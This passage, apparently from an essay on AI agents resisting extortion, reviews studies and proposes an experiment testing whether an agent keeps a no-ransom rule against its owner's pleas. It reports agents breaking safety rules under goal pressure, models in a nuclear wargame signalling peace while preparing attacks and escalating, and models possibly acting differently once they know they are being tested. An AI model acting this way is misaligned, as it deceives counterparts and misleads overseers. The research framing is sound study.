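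The surrogate-goal experiment used old models. Oesterheld and colleagues published it in April 2026 but did the fine-tuning in April 2024, on GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 also declined to rewrite so many of the threats that the three-step method produced answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Newer models follow long instructions much better, so the simple prompt's poor results may be out of date.

The reason for splitting the task into steps is more likely to last. The model in the final step is given only the rewritten threat, because a model that knew no real harm was coming might be less inclined to give in. An agent meant to refuse, by contrast, may be more inclined to give in if it knows how terrible the harm will be. An owner could therefore have one model decide whether a demand is a threat, and leave the response to another that is never given the hostages' photographs or the owner's messages.

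*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) found that agents tended to break a safety rule when they couldn't reach their goal while obeying it. Better reasoning made this worse, because the models used it to justify breaking the rule. One remedy under study, "pressure isolation", keeps signs of pressure away from the part of the system that makes decisions. A model guarding a town's ransom money would face a similar conflict if its goal were to protect the town but its rule forbade the payment that might save it.

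However, the owner can't correct an isolated model when it misclassifies an honest warning as a threat. And if the owner can undo the isolation, it doesn't bind them.

### Credibility, deadlines and hasty commitments

A threatener might try to judge an agent by what it announces. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested how closely models' actions matched their announcements by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games over a total of 329 turns. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides acted at the same time.

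The models reasoned about credibility without being told to deceive anyone. One concluded that its opponent's mismatched signals showed either deliberate deception or poor impulse control, and assumed deception. Models also signalled peaceful intentions while preparing to attack. If such an agent announces that it will never give in, that is therefore weak evidence that it will refuse, and a threatener would learn more from its instructions or its record.

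None of the models ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even under acute pressure, although they sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and the conflict sped up when each side found the other highly credible. A human-centred owner, however, wants an agent that refuses to pay but doesn't escalate. If the agent answered a threat against the monastery by attacking the threatener's factories, it would have refused to give in, but it might also get the town bombed.

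The games may exaggerate this danger. The models were competing to win, and every game produced a winner, whereas an owner with a monastery to protect mostly wants to be left alone. Payne cites earlier work by Lamparth and colleagues, who found models more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Those models were also very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario, so different instructions might have made Payne's models less aggressive.

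Deadlines changed the results sharply. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its open-ended games against the other two models, but only a third of those with a deadline. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and three-quarters of those with a deadline. It seemed passive when it had plenty of time, but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when running out of time meant defeat. Each model played only 12 games against its rivals, so the exact percentages mean little. But kidnappers and extorters usually set deadlines, so an agent's behavior in a test without a deadline may be a poor guide to how it would act under one.

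DiGiovanni worries about an earlier stage, when an agent decides whether to commit itself at all. In his research agenda, he proposed testing whether models make or recommend commitments that needlessly rule out safe Pareto improvements, including when a user asks for such a commitment. He also proposed giving a model time and tools to investigate before a high-stakes decision, then checking whether it commits without using them. He planned to start with conversations and move on to negotiations between agents, perhaps in Payne's nuclear simulation.

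According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), the group has since reported on its first tests of whether models are willing to make such commitments. The update gives no failure rates. DiGiovanni had warned that clear failures might appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and that evidence from current systems might not apply to future ones.

A model that fails this test might not keep a commitment to refuse threats, even though its willingness to commit without asking awkward questions might appeal to an owner who wants a refusal. If it agrees to "never pay" because its owner asks, it might later agree to pay if the owner asks for that instead.

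### An experiment on the owner's own plea

No published experiment seems to have given an agent a rule against paying and then let its own owner plead for an exception. Sonnet resisted pressure in the scheduling runs, but that pressure came from somebody else's assistant. Developers train assistants to serve the people they work for, so an assistant that resists another assistant may still give in to its owner at once.

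A direct test would put an agent in control of a payment. Its instructions would define what counts as a threat, forbid any concession to one, and say that the rule holds even if the owner later asks for an exception. A threatener would then seize something, and a person or another AI system playing the owner would try to make the agent pay. The owner could give a direct order, argue that this case is different, call the ransom a fee for information, or claim that the threatener has backed down and the money is for something else. Researchers would vary the stakes, from the records office to the town, and set a deadline in half the runs.

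They would also need comparison runs to tell a firm agent from one that is merely stubborn or easily fooled:

- The threat arrives but the owner says nothing, which shows how often the agent breaks the rule by itself.
- The owner orders an ordinary payment of the same size, which the agent should make.
- A firm gives an honest warning, like the one about the reservoir, and the agent should be willing to negotiate.
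- The owner reports a fault and orders the agent to shut down, which it should do.
- The threatener forges a message from the owner, which the agent should ignore.

An agent that refused every ransom but ignored the order to shut down would fail the test. If no model could pass both parts, that would be a good reason to rely on a separate lock on the money instead.

The number of test runs needed depends on what the refusal has to deter. For a demand of 1,000 dollars, an agent that never gives in during the test needs the following number of refusals in a row to show each level of credibility with 95 percent confidence.

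| Cost to the threatener of carrying out the threat | Credibility needed | Refusals in a row needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 dollars | 0.29 | 3 |
| 500 dollars | 0.67 | 8 |
| 100 dollars | 0.91 | 32 |
| 10 dollars | 0.99 | 302 |

Oesterheld and colleagues sampled each scenario 20 times. Twenty refusals out of 20 would be enough to deter Alice, whose button costs 500 dollars, but not if the button cost 100 dollars. Smith and colleagues used 100 runs for each pairing, but even 100 refusals could show only that the refusal rate was at least about 0.97.

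Testing the agent in single conversations would also make it look firmer than it is. If the agent refuses, its owner can restart it and try a different argument, and the agent may not remember the earlier conversation. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts works is about 40 percent. For that total to stay below 1 percent, the chance for each attempt would have to be less than 1 in 5,000. The test should therefore let the owner keep trying until the deadline and count the whole series as one run.

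The agent may also realise that nobody is really in danger. Smith and colleagues didn't control for this, and they note that a model that recognises it is in a test might behave more safely or more recklessly. A model that thinks the hostages are fictional could be more willing to let them die. Researchers could partly check this by asking the model afterwards whether it believed the threat, and by using small but real losses, such as deleting work that its owner wanted to keep.

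A second group of participants should play the threatener, to test whether threateners would believe that an agent will refuse to give in. Some would see only the owner's announcement, some the agent's instructions, and some the full record of its refusals. They would then decide whether to pay for the chance to make a threat. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because humans have less control over them. An automated refusal might be more credible for the same reason, but perhaps only if participants thought the owner couldn't override it.

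The record would also need updating whenever the owner replaced the model. Some evidence suggests that models' habits persist from one version to the next. In an earlier study of nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, Payne and Alloui-Cros found that Google's models exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's stayed cooperative even when it hurt them, and Anthropic's adapted flexibly. Payne saw striking similarities to these patterns in the newer models that played his nuclear games. If firmness against an owner's pleas also persisted, an owner could upgrade its agent without losing all the credibility the old one had earned. Running the same test on successive versions would show whether that firmness persists.
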